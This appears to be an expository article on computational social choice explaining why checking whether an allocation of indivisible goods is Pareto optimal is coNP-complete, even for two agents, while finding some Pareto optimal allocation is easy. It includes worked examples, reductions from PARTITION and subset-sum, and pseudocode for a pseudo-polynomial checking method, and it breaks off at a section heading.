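# Checking whether an allocation is Pareto optimal, and why it is harder than finding one that is

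## Allocations, Pareto optimality and the classes P, NP and coNP

An allocation of resources is Pareto optimal if no other allocation would make someone better off and nobody worse off. Economists treat this as a minimum standard. If three heirs have divided an estate and a further swap would benefit one of them without making the others worse off, the division was wasteful. Computational social choice studies how much computation it takes to meet such standards. When the items are indivisible, finding a Pareto optimal allocation is usually trivial, but checking whether a given allocation is Pareto optimal is coNP-complete, even for two people who each value a bundle at the sum of the values of its items. This means, roughly, that a fast general method for checking would also yield fast methods for thousands of other problems for which none is known.

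### Agents, objects and dominance

There are *n* people, called agents, and *m* objects. An allocation gives each object whole to exactly one agent. An agent may receive several objects or none, and the objects she receives are her bundle. We write (o2 o4 | o1 | o3 o5) for the allocation that gives o2 and o4 to agent 1, o1 to agent 2, and o3 and o5 to agent 3.

Each agent *i* attaches a non-negative number $u_i(o)$, her utility, to each object *o*. Utilities are additive if her value for a bundle *S* is the sum of her values for the objects in it:

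$$u_i(S)=\sum_{o\in S}u_i(o).$$

Additivity rules out a pair of shoes worth more than the two shoes apart, or a second umbrella that adds less value than the first. But it keeps the description short, since *m* numbers determine how much an agent values each of the $2^m$ bundles she might get. It also makes a hardness result stronger, because complicated preferences can't explain the difficulty.

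Let *p(i)* be agent *i*'s bundle under allocation *p*. *Efficient Reallocation under Additive and Responsive Preferences* (Aziz, Biró and colleagues, 2016) defines an allocation *q* as dominating *p* if $u_i(q(i))\ge u_i(p(i))$ for every agent *i*, with strict inequality for at least one. Moving from *p* to *q* is then a Pareto improvement, and an allocation is Pareto optimal if no other allocation dominates it. When the agents already own things, an allocation is individually rational if it leaves every agent at least as well off as she was at the start, so the starting allocation is always individually rational. A Pareto improvement on the starting allocation is an individually rational reallocation in which at least one agent gains.

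Pareto dominance depends only on how each agent compares allocations on her own scale. If agent 2 multiplied all her values by a thousand, the same allocations would dominate the same others.

Bu and Tao (2026) note in *Fair and Efficient Allocations* that a Pareto optimal allocation always exists because the number of allocations is finite. We can start from any allocation and, as long as another allocation dominates the current one, move to it. Each move raises the sum of the agents' utilities, so no allocation repeats and the process must stop at a Pareto optimal one. This is a poor algorithm, though, because each move requires looking for a dominating allocation, which is the checking problem itself.

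### Three agents and five objects

Aziz and colleagues illustrate the definitions with these utilities:

| | o1 | o2 | o3 | o4 | o5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent 2 | 10 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Agent 3 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

The starting allocation *p* is (o2 o4 | o1 | o3 o5). Agent 1 gets 8 + 2 = 10 from it, agent 2 gets 10, and agent 3 gets 3 + 3 = 6. The paper prints 12 for agent 1, an addition error that does not affect the example. The alternative allocation *q* is (o1 | o2 o3 o5 | o4). Agent 1 gives up two objects for the one she likes best and rises to 16. Agent 2 loses o1 but gets three objects worth 4 + 3 + 4 = 11 to her. Agent 3 exchanges two objects worth 3 each for one worth 6, so her total stays the same. Two agents gain and nobody loses, so *q* dominates *p*, and *p* is not Pareto optimal.

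The allocation *q* is itself Pareto optimal. An allocation that dominates it would have to give agent 1 at least 16, agent 2 at least 11 and agent 3 at least 6. Agent 1 values the four objects other than o1 at 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15, so she must keep o1. Agent 2 then has to reach 11 from o2, o3, o4 and o5, which are worth 4, 3, 3 and 4 to her. Any two of them give at most 8, and three give 11 only if they include both o2 and o5, so she needs o2, o5 and at least one of o3 and o4. That leaves at most one of o3 and o4 for agent 3, and only o4 is worth 6 to her. Only *q* meets all three minimums, so no allocation dominates it.

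The same kind of reasoning, with the lower floors of 10, 10 and 6, picks out every allocation that is individually rational relative to *p*. There are five:

| Allocation | Utilities | |
|---|---|---|
| (o2 o4 \| o1 \| o3 o5) | 10, 10, 6 | the start, *p* |
| (o2 o3 o5 \| o1 \| o4) | 13, 10, 6 | dominates *p*, but *q* dominates it |
| (o2 o3 \| o1 \| o4 o5) | 12, 10, 9 | Pareto optimal |
| (o2 o3 \| o1 o5 \| o4) | 12, 14, 6 | Pareto optimal |
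| (o1 \| o2 o3 o5 \| o4) | 16, 11, 6 | Pareto optimal; this is *q* |

Aziz and colleagues remark that *q* is the only allocation here that is both individually rational and Pareto optimal, but under their utilities the other two are as well. Agent 1 would choose the third, agent 2 the second and agent 3 the first. None of the three allocations dominates another, so Pareto optimality is not enough to choose between them.

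### Why trying every allocation fails

With *n* agents, each of the *m* objects can go to any of *n* places, so there are $n^m$ allocations. The example has $3^5=243$, few enough to check by hand. Two agents and 60 objects have more than $10^{18}$ allocations, and a machine that checked a billion per second would need about 36 years. With 100 objects it would need about 40 trillion years, even though the input, 200 utilities and a list of who owns what, fits on a page or two.

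A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the length of the input, such as the square or the cube. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that have such a method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes membership in P as the accepted test of whether a problem is feasible to solve. Going through all allocations takes far more than polynomial time, because each additional object multiplies the work by *n*.

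A problem with a huge number of candidates is not necessarily hard, however. Finding a Pareto optimal allocation is easy, even though it means picking one of the same $n^m$ possibilities, so we need something other than the number of candidates to tell which problems are hard.

### Short proofs of "no", and the missing short proof of "yes"

A certificate is a short piece of evidence that is quick to verify, however long it took to find. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every instance with the answer "yes" has a certificate that one can verify in polynomial time, and in coNP if every instance with the answer "no" has one. Swapping the two answers turns a problem in one class into a problem in the other.

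The question "Does some allocation dominate *p*?" is in NP, with a dominating allocation as the certificate. In the example, *q* is a certificate that *p* is dominated. A verifier checks that *q* hands out each object exactly once, adds up what each agent gets under *p* and under *q*, and compares the totals. In general this takes about 2*m* additions and *n* comparisons, far fewer steps than trying all $n^m$ allocations. "Is *p* Pareto optimal?" is the same question with the answers swapped, so it is in coNP, which means that every "no" has a short proof.

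A "yes", by contrast, is a claim about all the other allocations at once. For *q* there was a short argument, because agent 1 values o1 above everything else combined. That settled where o1 goes, and the rest followed in a few lines. But with two agents and a hundred objects of roughly similar worth, there may be no object whose place is certain, and no evident way to cover the $2^{100}$ possibilities except to go through them. The same asymmetry appears in logic. A single counterexample refutes the claim that a formula is true under every assignment of true and false to its variables, but confirming the claim requires somehow covering all $2^k$ assignments when there are *k* variables.

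Although there is no evident way to give a short proof that an allocation is Pareto optimal, every Pareto optimal allocation could in principle have one. Every problem in P lies in both NP and coNP, because a fast algorithm that answers the question is as good as a certificate. The argument against such proofs existing relies on the notion of completeness.

### Reductions and completeness

A reduction from problem X to problem Y is a polynomial-time translation that turns every instance of X into an instance of Y with the same answer. If we can solve Y fast, we can therefore solve X fast by translating it into Y first. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it. It is complete for the class if it also belongs to the class, which makes it one of the hardest problems in the class.

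Checking whether an allocation is Pareto optimal is coNP-complete. *Three New Complexity Results for Resource Allocation Problems* (2008) contains a proof for additive utilities, and Aziz and colleagues give one that needs only two agents.

1. A polynomial-time method for checking would give one for every problem in coNP and, with the answers swapped, for every problem in NP. P and NP would be the same class.
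2. If every Pareto optimal allocation had a short proof of its optimality, then every "yes" in every coNP problem would have one too: translate the instance into an allocation and attach the proof for that allocation. NP and coNP would be the same class.

Hardly anyone expects either, but both questions are open, and P versus NP is perhaps the most prominent open problem in mathematics. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow is convinced that the two classes differ but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity, 2026). Either all or none of tens of thousands of problems can be solved in polynomial time, depending on whether P equals NP. They include finding 300 users of a social network who are all friends with one another, and finding the shortest tour through a list of cities.

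The exponential time hypothesis is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. It held that satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true, takes time $2^{cn}$ for some constant *c* > 0 on formulas with *n* variables and at most three variables per clause. Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that a proof published in October 2026 refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm that takes time $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$, apart from a polynomial factor. This grows more slowly than any true exponential but faster than any polynomial. The coNP-completeness of checking therefore supports the claim that no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP, but it is unwise to infer more from it.

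### Large numbers and small ones

The size of the utilities also matters. The length of an input is measured in digits, and a number with only 60 binary digits can exceed the age of the universe in seconds. A method may therefore be fast when the utilities are small and impractically slow when they are large, even though the input is only a little longer.

Aziz and colleagues describe such a method for whole-number utilities and a fixed number of agents. It builds a list of the utility totals that the agents can reach together. In the example the list starts with (0, 0, 0). Object o1 can go to any of the three agents, which gives (16, 0, 0), (0, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 6). Object o2 extends each of these in three ways, and the process continues through o5. When two partial allocations give the same totals, the list keeps one entry for both, because assigning the remaining objects has the same effect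 on each. The final list contains every combination of utilities that any allocation achieves, so the given allocation is Pareto optimal exactly when no entry dominates its totals.

The method's speed comes entirely from the merging. With two agents, 100 objects and utilities from 0 to 10, neither agent's total can exceed 1,000, so the list never holds more than $1001^2$ entries, about a million, compared with $2^{100}$ allocations. An ordinary computer can process that many entries quickly. If the utilities have 30 digits each, the bound on the list's length rises to around $10^{64}$, which is more than the number of allocations, and the method may be no better than trying them all.

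Running times of this kind, polynomial in the numbers themselves but not in their number of digits, are called pseudo-polynomial. If *W* is the largest sum of utilities that any allocation achieves, building the list takes on the order of $W^n\cdot n\cdot m$ steps. A problem is weakly hard if its hardness depends on large numbers, and strongly hard if it stays hard even when the numbers are no larger than some fixed power of the input's length. Checking is weakly hard for two agents or any larger fixed number. The method's running time grows exponentially with the number of agents, and Aziz and colleagues prove that checking is strongly hard when that number is unlimited.

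## Why finding some Pareto optimal allocation is easy

A planner who still holds all the objects and has no obligations to anyone can easily find a Pareto optimal allocation. She does not have to search through the $n^m$ allocations, because she can pick one whose optimality is easy to prove.

### Each object to whoever values it most

The planner takes the objects one at a time and gives each to an agent who has the highest utility for it, breaking ties in any way. In the example with three agents and five objects, agent 1 gets o1, o2 and o3, agent 2 gets o5, and agent 3 gets o4. Their utilities under this allocation, (o1 o2 o3 | o5 | o4), are 28, 4 and 6. The planner looks at only 15 numbers, or *n* times *m* for *n* agents and *m* objects.

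To see why the result is Pareto optimal, add up the utilities of all the agents. Write *h(o)* for the agent who holds object *o* under an allocation *p*. Because utilities are additive, the sum breaks up into one term per object:

$$\sum_{i} u_i(p(i))=\sum_{o} u_{h(o)}(o).$$

Who gets o2 has no effect on the term for o1, so choosing the largest value for each object separately gives the largest possible sum, which is 38 here. A Pareto improvement would raise somebody's utility and lower nobody's, so it would raise the sum above its maximum, which is impossible.

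The proof uses the sum of utilities only as a device, so it doesn't assume that different people's utilities can be compared, and neither does Pareto dominance. If agent 2 multiplied all her values by a thousand, the method would give her all five objects, and that allocation would be Pareto optimal too. The argument also works for a weighted sum of utilities, as long as every weight is positive.

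Bu and Tao point out that it is also easy to check whether a given allocation maximizes the sum, by seeing whether each object is with an agent who values it most. An allocation that passes this check is Pareto optimal, but one that fails may or may not be. The allocation *q* = (o1 | o2 o3 o5 | o4) fails because agent 2 holds o2 and values it at 4 while agent 1 values it at 8, yet *q* is Pareto optimal. The allocation (o2 o3 o5 | o1 | o4) also fails, and it is not Pareto optimal because *q* dominates it.

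### Everything to one agent

The planner can also give all the objects to agent 1. Any other allocation takes at least one object away from her, which makes her worse off if she values every object positively, so no other allocation dominates this one. *On Pareto-Optimal and Fair Allocations with Personalized Bi-Valued Utilities* (Jin and Tao, 2025) uses this example to show how easy it is to find a Pareto optimal allocation when all values are positive. In fact, only agent 1's values have to be positive. The planner doesn't need to know what they are, as long as she knows that losing any object would make agent 1 worse off.

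The method can fail when an agent values an object at zero. Suppose agent 1 values o1 at 5 and o2 at 0, and agent 2 values o1 at 1 and o2 at 3. Giving both objects to agent 1 is not Pareto optimal, because moving o2 to agent 2 keeps agent 1's utility at 5 and raises agent 2's from 0 to 3.

Sometimes the difficulty is missing information. Aziz and colleagues consider a planner who knows how each agent ranks the single objects but not the agents' utilities. If every agent always prefers more objects to fewer, the planner can still reach a Pareto optimal allocation by giving everything to one agent. If some agents may be indifferent between having an object and not having it, she cannot be sure that this allocation is optimal. For example, if agent 1 ranks o1 above o2, the planner cannot tell whether agent 1 values o2 a little or not at all. More computation cannot resolve this, because an allocation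 can be optimal under one set of utilities and not under another that fits the same rankings.

### Letting the agents choose in turn

Serial dictatorship is a more general method. The planner puts the agents in some order and lets each choose what she likes best, given the choices of those before her. Echenique, Root and Sandomirskiy (2022), in *Efficiency in Random Resource Allocation and Social Choice*, define it in a way that handles ties. The first agent keeps all the outcomes she likes best, the second keeps her favourites among those, and so on down the order. Any outcome left at the end is Pareto optimal.

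For the proof, suppose that *x* survives and that some other outcome *y* dominates it, so every agent likes *y* at least as much as *x*. The first agent kept *x* because nothing was better for her, so she must have kept *y* too. The second agent then had both available and kept *x*, so she also kept *y*, and the same holds for every later agent. But at least one agent strictly prefers *y*. Since *y* was still available on her turn, she would have struck out *x*, which contradicts the assumption that *x* survived. The proof doesn't require additivity, or even objects, so it applies to any finite set of outcomes over which people have consistent preferences.

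With additive utilities and no limit on the size of a bundle, the method is close to giving everything to one agent. Agent 1's favourite allocations are those that give her every object she values above zero, so the later agents determine only who gets the objects that are worthless to her. In the small example above, agent 1 takes o1, agent 2 takes o2, and the result is optimal. In practice, each agent in turn takes all the remaining objects she values above zero, and the planner can give any object nobody wants to anyone.

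Ties cause more trouble when each agent may take only one object. Krysta, Manlove and colleagues (2014), in *Size versus truthfulness in the House Allocation problem*, give a two-agent example. Agent 1 likes o1 and o2 equally, and agent 2 wants only o1. If agent 1 goes first and takes o1, agent 2 gets nothing. The only Pareto optimal outcome gives o2 to agent 1 and o1 to agent 2, so ties can't be settled until the later agents have had their turns. The list of outcomes that are still possible could become enormous, so Krysta and colleagues instead let earlier agents move. When a new agent wants an object that someone already holds, the method looks for a chain of moves in which the holder shifts to another object she likes just as much, that object's holder does the same, and so on until the last agent takes a free object. Nobody in the chain ends up worse off, and the search takes polynomial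 time.

The result can be dominated if the agents pick single objects in rotation instead of each choosing her whole share in one turn, as *Efficiency, Sequenceability and Deal-Optimality in Fair Division of Indivisible Goods* (Beynier, Bouveret and colleagues, 2018) shows.

### An answer that is easier to find than to check

Finding a Pareto optimal allocation takes a single pass through the utilities, while checking whether a given allocation is Pareto optimal is coNP-complete even for two agents. With most familiar hard problems, checking is easier than finding. Filling in a sudoku may take an evening, but a minute is enough to check someone else's solution. The textbook *P, NP, and NP-Completeness* (Goldreich, 2008) introduces the P versus NP question by asking whether finding solutions is harder than checking them.

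Goldreich regards the ability to recognize a correct answer as a natural prerequisite for asking how hard it is to find one. He calls the exceptions "unnatural", and the one he gives as an exercise is artificial. In it, the answer 1 is correct for every question, while the answer 0 is correct for only some, and no algorithm can tell which. Finding a correct answer is trivial because one can always reply 1, but no algorithm can check every proposed answer, since that would require deciding whether 0 is correct.

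Finding a Pareto optimal allocation is easy because the person looking for one can choose an allocation whose optimality has a short proof. For example, she can choose one that maximizes the sum of the agents' utilities, or she can give everything to agent 1, who would be worse off losing any of it. Someone who checks an allocation has to work with the one she is given. A court reviewing the division of an estate must assess the division the heirs actually made, which may come with no reason why it should be optimal.

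Running one of the easy methods does not help the checker. Suppose she wants to know whether *q*, with utilities 16, 11 and 6, is optimal. Giving each object to whoever values it most yields utilities of 28, 4 and 6. Agent 1 prefers this allocation and agent 2 prefers *q*, so neither dominates the other. Likewise, neither this allocation nor the starting allocation *p*, with utilities 10, 10 and 6, dominates the other, although *p* is not optimal. Knowing one Pareto optimal allocation therefore doesn't help her decide whether another allocation is optimal, unless the first dominates the second.

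The same pattern appears when agents split into groups instead of receiving objects. *Optimal Partitions in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* (Aziz, Brandt and Seedig, 2010) studies agents who each have a value for every other agent, which may be positive or negative. An agent's value for a group is the sum of her values for its other members. If no value is zero, serial dictatorship quickly finds a Pareto optimal division into groups. One agent forms a group with everyone she likes, then one of the remaining agents does the same with those still available, and so on. Checking whether a given division is Pareto optimal, however, is coNP-complete. Aziz, Brandt and Seedig describe this as a natural problem in which verifying a solution is presumably harder than finding one. Finding a Pareto optimal division becomes NP-hard if it must also leave every agent at least as well off as she would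 be alone.

### When nobody may lose

The easy methods don't depend on what each agent already owns. If agents 1, 2 and 3 already own their bundles under *p*, giving each object to whoever values it most cuts agent 2's utility from 10 to 4. Giving everything to one agent leaves the other two with nothing. Neither result is individually rational relative to *p*, so an agent left worse off would refuse it if they could.

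An individually rational and Pareto optimal allocation always exists, because a series of Pareto improvements starting from *p* must end at one. But Aziz and colleagues prove a lemma that connects finding such an allocation with checking whether a given allocation is Pareto optimal.

**Lemma.** If a polynomial-time algorithm finds an individually rational and Pareto optimal allocation for every starting allocation, then there is a polynomial-time algorithm that checks whether a given allocation is Pareto optimal.

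*Proof.* Let *A* be the algorithm that finds an individually rational, Pareto optimal allocation, and let *p* be the allocation to check. Let *r* be the allocation that *A* returns when it starts from *p*. Since *r* is individually rational, $u_i(r(i))\ge u_i(p(i))$ for every agent *i*, so the total utility under *r* is at least the total under *p*.

- If some agent has strictly more under *r*, then *r* dominates *p*, so *p* is not Pareto optimal.
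- If every agent has exactly the same under both, then *p* is Pareto optimal. Any allocation that dominated *p* would also dominate *r*, because dominance depends only on the totals, and *r* is Pareto optimal.

Apart from one run of *A*, this only requires comparing the agents' totals, which is quick. ∎

The easy methods often return an allocation that cannot be compared with the starting one, because some people prefer the first and others prefer the second. An individually rational result leaves nobody worse off than at the start, so it is always either better for someone or equally good for everyone.

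Here is the lemma at work on three allocations from the example:

| Allocation to check | Its utilities | Utilities that *A* can return | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (o2 o4 \| o1 \| o3 o5), the start *p* | 10, 10, 6 | 12, 10, 9 or 12, 14, 6 or 16, 11, 6 | not optimal |
| (o2 o3 o5 \| o1 \| o4) | 13, 10, 6 | 16, 11, 6 | not optimal |
| (o1 \| o2 o3 o5 \| o4), which is *q* | 16, 11, 6 | 16, 11, 6 | Pareto optimal |

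Given *p*, *A* may return any of three allocations. Each gives at least one agent more than she had under *p*, so any of them shows that *p* is not Pareto optimal. Given *q*, *A* can only return *q* itself.

Since checking is coNP-complete, the lemma implies that finding an individually rational and Pareto optimal allocation is NP-hard, even for two agents. Under additive utilities, either both tasks can be done in polynomial time or neither can. A polynomial-time method for checking would imply P = NP. One could then determine in polynomial time whether some individually rational allocation has a sum of utilities of at least *k*, use such answers to find the largest possible sum, and find an allocation that reaches it by fixing the objects one after another. That allocation is Pareto optimal, because any allocation that dominated it would also be individually rational and would have a larger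 sum.

### Why the easy methods don't survive the new condition

Serial dictatorship can be modified so that agents choose only among the individually rational allocations. The outcome is still Pareto optimal. Any allocation that dominated it would leave everyone at least as well off and so would also be individually rational, which means the earlier proof still applies. However, the first agent's choice is no longer easy to make.

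Take two agents and four objects with these utilities:

| | o1 | o2 | o3 | o4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Agent 2 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Agent 1 starts with o1, worth 7 to her, and agent 2 starts with the other three objects, worth 9 to her. Agent 2 values all four objects together at 15, so agent 1 can take any bundle worth at most 15 − 9 = 6 to agent 2 without making agent 2 worse off. Agent 1 picks the bundle within that limit that she values most. She can keep o1, which agent 2 values at 6 and she values at 7, take o3 and o4, which agent 2 values at 5 and she values at 7, or take o2 and o4, which agent 2 values at 6 and she values at 8. The last option is best for her, so the result is (o2 o4 | o1 o3), with utilities 8 and 9.

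This is the knapsack problem, in which one packs the most valuable selection of items into a bag with a weight limit. Agent 1's utilities are the values, and agent 2's utilities are the weights. Knapsack is NP-hard. Without a starting allocation, the problem becomes trivial because agent 2's minimum is zero, so the limit disappears and agent 1 takes everything she wants.

When the utilities are small whole numbers and the number of agents is fixed, the method from the previous section that lists all achievable totals can also find a Pareto optimal allocation that gives every agent at least as much as she started with. Aziz and colleagues store one example allocation with each entry in the list, remove every entry that leaves some agent worse off than she started, and pick any remaining entry that no other entry dominates.

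### What this means for people who already own things

The lemma distinguishes allocating unowned items from improving an existing allocation. A charity distributing donated equipment starts with nobody owning anything, so it can find a Pareto optimal allocation with almost no computation. Colleagues who want to improve a shift roster, or heirs who have already divided the furniture, start from an allocation that each of them can insist on keeping. They face the hard problem, even if they only want some Pareto optimal outcome rather than the best one by some measure.

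Agents can trade without checking whether their allocation is Pareto optimal. Beynier and colleagues describe agents who begin with an allocation and exchange objects for as long as they find deals that benefit everyone involved. The difficulty comes when the trading stops, because the agents can't be certain that no deal remains, including complicated ones that involve many agents and objects, without checking that their allocation is Pareto optimal.

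Ownership alone does not make the problem hard. In the housing market, each agent owns one object and ends up with one. Krysta and colleagues review the known results for this model. The usual aim is a core allocation, from which no group of agents could all gain by trading only what its members brought. A single agent counts as a group, so a core allocation leaves nobody worse off than at the start. If no agent is indifferent between two objects, there is exactly one core allocation, and it is Pareto optimal. With indifference, a core allocation may fail to be Pareto optimal, but polynomial-time algorithms can find one that is. These markets are easier because every trade is one object for one object. When agents hold bundles, someone may give up one object only in return for two or three others that together are worth as much to her, and the whole exchange must be acceptable to everyone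 involved.

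## Why checking is hard even with two agents

Checking is hard even with two agents who agree about almost everything, because one object can be traded for several. Suppose agent 1 owns one valuable object and agent 2 owns many less valuable ones. Agent 2 values agent 1's object very slightly more than agent 1 does, so moving it to agent 2 would create a small gain. Agent 1 will give it up only for objects that agent 1 values at least as much, and agent 2 can't give noticeably more than that without losing. A Pareto improvement therefore exists only if the values of some selection of agent 2's objects add up to exactly the right amount, and nobody knows a fast general method for deciding whether such a selection exists.

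### From splitting numbers to checking an allocation

PARTITION is the problem of deciding whether a list of positive whole numbers, called weights, with an even sum 2*M* can be split into two groups that each sum to *M*. The weights 1, 2 and 3 can, because 1 + 2 = 3, but the weights 1 and 3 can't. PARTITION is NP-complete, and Aziz and colleagues use it to prove that checking is hard for two agents.

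Given weights $w_1,\dots,w_t$, they create one object for each weight and one additional object *b*, with these utilities:

| | b | o1 | o2 | … | ot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | $M$ | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | … | $w_t$ |
| Agent 2 | $M+\varepsilon$ | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | … | $w_t$ |

Here ε is any number strictly between 0 and 1. The allocation to check, *p*, gives *b* to agent 1 and everything else to agent 2, so their utilities are *M* and 2*M*.

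**Claim.** The allocation *p* is not Pareto optimal if and only if the weights split into two groups with equal sums.

*Proof that a split gives an improvement.* Let *S* be a group of objects whose weights sum to *M*. Agent 2 gives *S* to agent 1 in return for *b*. Agent 1's total stays at *M*. Agent 2 keeps objects worth *M* and gains *b*, so her total rises from 2*M* to 2*M* + ε.

*From an improvement to a split.* Let *q* be an allocation that dominates *p*. Suppose first that agent 1 still has *b* under *q*. Then agent 2 can reach 2*M* only by keeping all the other objects, which makes *q* the same allocation as *p*. So agent 2 must have *b*. Let *S* be the set of objects that agent 1 now holds, and *w(S)* the sum of their weights. Agent 1 is no worse off, so $w(S)\ge M$. Agent 2 is no worse off either, so

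$$M+\varepsilon+\bigl(2M-w(S)\bigr)\ge 2M,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad w(S)\le M+\varepsilon.$$

The weights are whole numbers, so *w(S)* is a whole number too, and the only whole number from *M* to *M* + ε is *M* itself. The objects in *S* therefore carry exactly half the total weight. ∎

The last step requires ε to be below 1. Take the weights 1 and 3, which have no equal split. Here *M* = 2, and agent 2 can trade objects with total weight between 2 and 2 + ε for *b*. With ε = ½, no selection has a sum in that range, so *p* is Pareto optimal, as it should be. With ε = 1, the range would extend to 3, so agent 2 could give the object of weight 3 for *b*. Agent 1 would rise from 2 to 3 and agent 2 would stay at 4, which would be a Pareto improvement even though no equal split exists.

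Writing down the utilities takes little longer than copying the weights, so a polynomial-time method for checking would also solve PARTITION in polynomial time. Since checking is also in coNP, it is coNP-complete for two agents. The result extends to any larger number of agents, because we can add agents who own nothing and value every object at zero. They can't gain, and if they receive anything in an improvement, we can give it to agent 1 instead and still have an improvement.

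In these instances, every allocation that gives *b* to agent 2 is Pareto optimal because it maximizes the sum of the utilities. But most of these allocations leave one agent worse off than under *p*. If an equal split exists, any individually rational and Pareto optimal allocation must give agent 1 exactly half the weight, so finding such an allocation also gives the split.

### The weights 1, 2 and 3

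For these weights *M* = 3. With ε = ½, agent 1 values *b*, o1, o2 and o3 at 3, 1, 2 and 3, and agent 2 values them at 3½, 1, 2 and 3. Under *p* = (b | o1 o2 o3) the utilities are 3 and 6. Here is every payment that agent 2 could make for *b*:

| Agent 2 pays | Agent 1 then has | Agent 2 then has | |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 9½ | agent 1 loses |
| o1 | 1 | 8½ | agent 1 loses |
| o2 | 2 | 7½ | agent 1 loses |
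| o3 | 3 | 6½ | Pareto improvement |
| o1 o2 | 3 | 6½ | Pareto improvement |
| o1 o3 | 4 | 5½ | agent 2 loses |
| o2 o3 | 5 | 4½ | agent 2 loses |
| o1 o2 o3 | 6 | 3½ | agent 2 loses |

The two improvements correspond to the two halves of the split 3 = 1 + 2. With three weights, there are eight subsets that could be given in exchange, and each additional weight doubles that number.

### Agents who rank the objects identically

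Aziz and colleagues state their theorem for two agents who rank the single objects in the same order. The example above is a slight exception, since agent 1 is indifferent between *b* and o3 while agent 2 prefers *b*. This happens only when one weight equals *M*, and then the answer to PARTITION is yes, because that weight alone makes up one half. The problem is just as hard without such cases, and in all the others the two agents rank the single objects in the same order.

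Checking is therefore hard even when the agents agree on which objects are better. If two agents rank all the objects identically, no trade of one object for another can be a Pareto improvement, because any such trade that benefits one agent hurts the other. In any improvement, at least one agent must give up several objects, so the exact utilities matter. If the two agents also had identical utilities, checking would be trivial, because the sum of their utilities would be the same for every allocation and no allocation could dominate another. A difference of ε between their values for one object is enough to make checking coNP-complete.

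The reduction comes from *Manipulating picking sequences*, where Bouveret and Lang study a procedure in which agents take turns choosing objects in a fixed order. They ask whether a group of agents can all do at least as well, and some of them better, by coordinating their choices instead of each taking the best object left. In their two-agent instances, A picks once, B then picks *p* times, where *p* is the number of weights, and A picks *p* more times. If both choose honestly, A takes the big object first, B takes all the weighted objects, and A is left with *p* worthless ones. If the weights can be split equally, both can do better by coordinating so that A gets one half and B gets the big object and the other half. The worthless objects fill the remaining turns, so A can end up with any number of weighted objects. In this version, A values the big object at slightly less than half the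 total weight and B at slightly more, so both gain strictly.

Bouveret and Lang remark that this hardness arises because finding a Pareto-improving exchange between two agents with additive utilities is already hard, and that it has little to do with picking sequences. They suspected that the result was known.

### Starting from an allocation without envy

In the reduction from PARTITION, agent 1 values her starting bundle at half of what she thinks agent 2's is worth, so she envies agent 2. Bu and Tao prove that checking is still hard for two agents when the starting allocation is envy-free, meaning that neither agent values the other's bundle above her own.

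The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the whole numbers $a_1,\dots,a_n$, with sum *A*, add up to exactly *k*. Agent 1 holds one object for each number, and both agents value these objects at the numbers themselves. Agent 2 holds two more objects, *h* and *h′*. Agent 2 values them at *k* and *A* − *k*, and agent 1 values them at *k* + ε and *A* − *k* − ε. Each agent values both bundles at *A*, so neither envies the other. The only object that agent 1 values more than agent 2 does is *h*, so any improvement must move *h* to agent 1 and leave *h′* where it is. In return, agent 1 can give up objects worth at most *k* + ε, and agent 2 must receive objects worth at least *k*. As before, those objects must be worth exactly *k*.

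With the numbers 2, 5 and 6 and the target 7, both agents start with a value of 13. Agent 1 can trade the objects worth 2 and 5 for *h*. If ε = ½, she then has 6 + 7½ = 13½, and agent 2 still has 6 + 7 = 13. With the target 10, no subset of the numbers adds up to the target, so no such trade exists and the starting allocation is Pareto optimal.

With two agents, an envy-free allocation gives each agent at least half of what all the objects are worth to her, and a Pareto improvement makes neither agent worse off. So the agents can always get from such an allocation to a Pareto optimal one through Pareto improvements, without creating envy. Bu and Tao's result means that it is hard to tell whether any improvement exists.

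### Listing the totals that the agents can reach

Both reductions need weights with many digits. For small numbers and a fixed number of agents, the method of Aziz and colleagues that lists all achievable totals is fast enough. Here it is as pseudocode for checking an allocation *p*, where each vector in the list *L* records one total per agent:

```
L ← {(0, ..., 0)}
for each object o:
    L' ← empty set
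    for each vector v in L and each agent i:
        add to L' a copy of v with its i-th entry raised by u_i(o)
    L ← L'
if some vector in L dominates (u_1(p(1)), ..., u_n(p(n))):
    answer "not Pareto optimal"
otherwise:
    answer "Pareto optimal"
```

*L* is a set, so it contains each vector only once.

The method is correct because, after the first *k* objects, *L* contains exactly the vectors of the allocations of those objects. This is true at the start, when there are no objects to allocate and everyone has zero. Suppose it is true after *k* objects. Any allocation of the first *k* + 1 objects gives the last one to some agent *i*. Without that object, it is an allocation of the first *k*, so its vector is already in *L*, and the loop produces the new vector by raising the *i*-th entry. The loop adds no other vectors, because each one it adds comes from giving the new object to some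 agent. After the last object, *L* therefore contains exactly the vectors of the complete allocations.

The method needs whole-number utilities, so in the example with weights 1, 2 and 3 we can double all of agent 2's values, which does not affect dominance. She then values o1, o2, o3 and *b* at 2, 4, 6 and 7, and the allocation *p* has the vector (3, 12).

| After object | Vectors in the list |
|---|---|
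| o1 | (1, 0) (0, 2) |
| o2 | (3, 0) (2, 2) (1, 4) (0, 6) |
| o3 | (6, 0) (5, 2) (4, 4) (3, 6) (2, 8) (1, 10) (0, 12) |
| b | (9, 0) (8, 2) (7, 4) (6, 6) (5, 8) (4, 10) (3, 12) (6, 7) (5, 9) (4, 11) (3, 13) (2, 15) (1, 17) (0, 19) |

The final list contains (3, 13), which dominates (3, 12), so *p* is not Pareto optimal. There are eight ways to hand out o1, o2 and o3, but the third row has only seven vectors because giving agent 1 just o3 and giving her o1 and o2 both lead to (3, 6). These two selections are the two halves of the equal split.

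### How long the list can get

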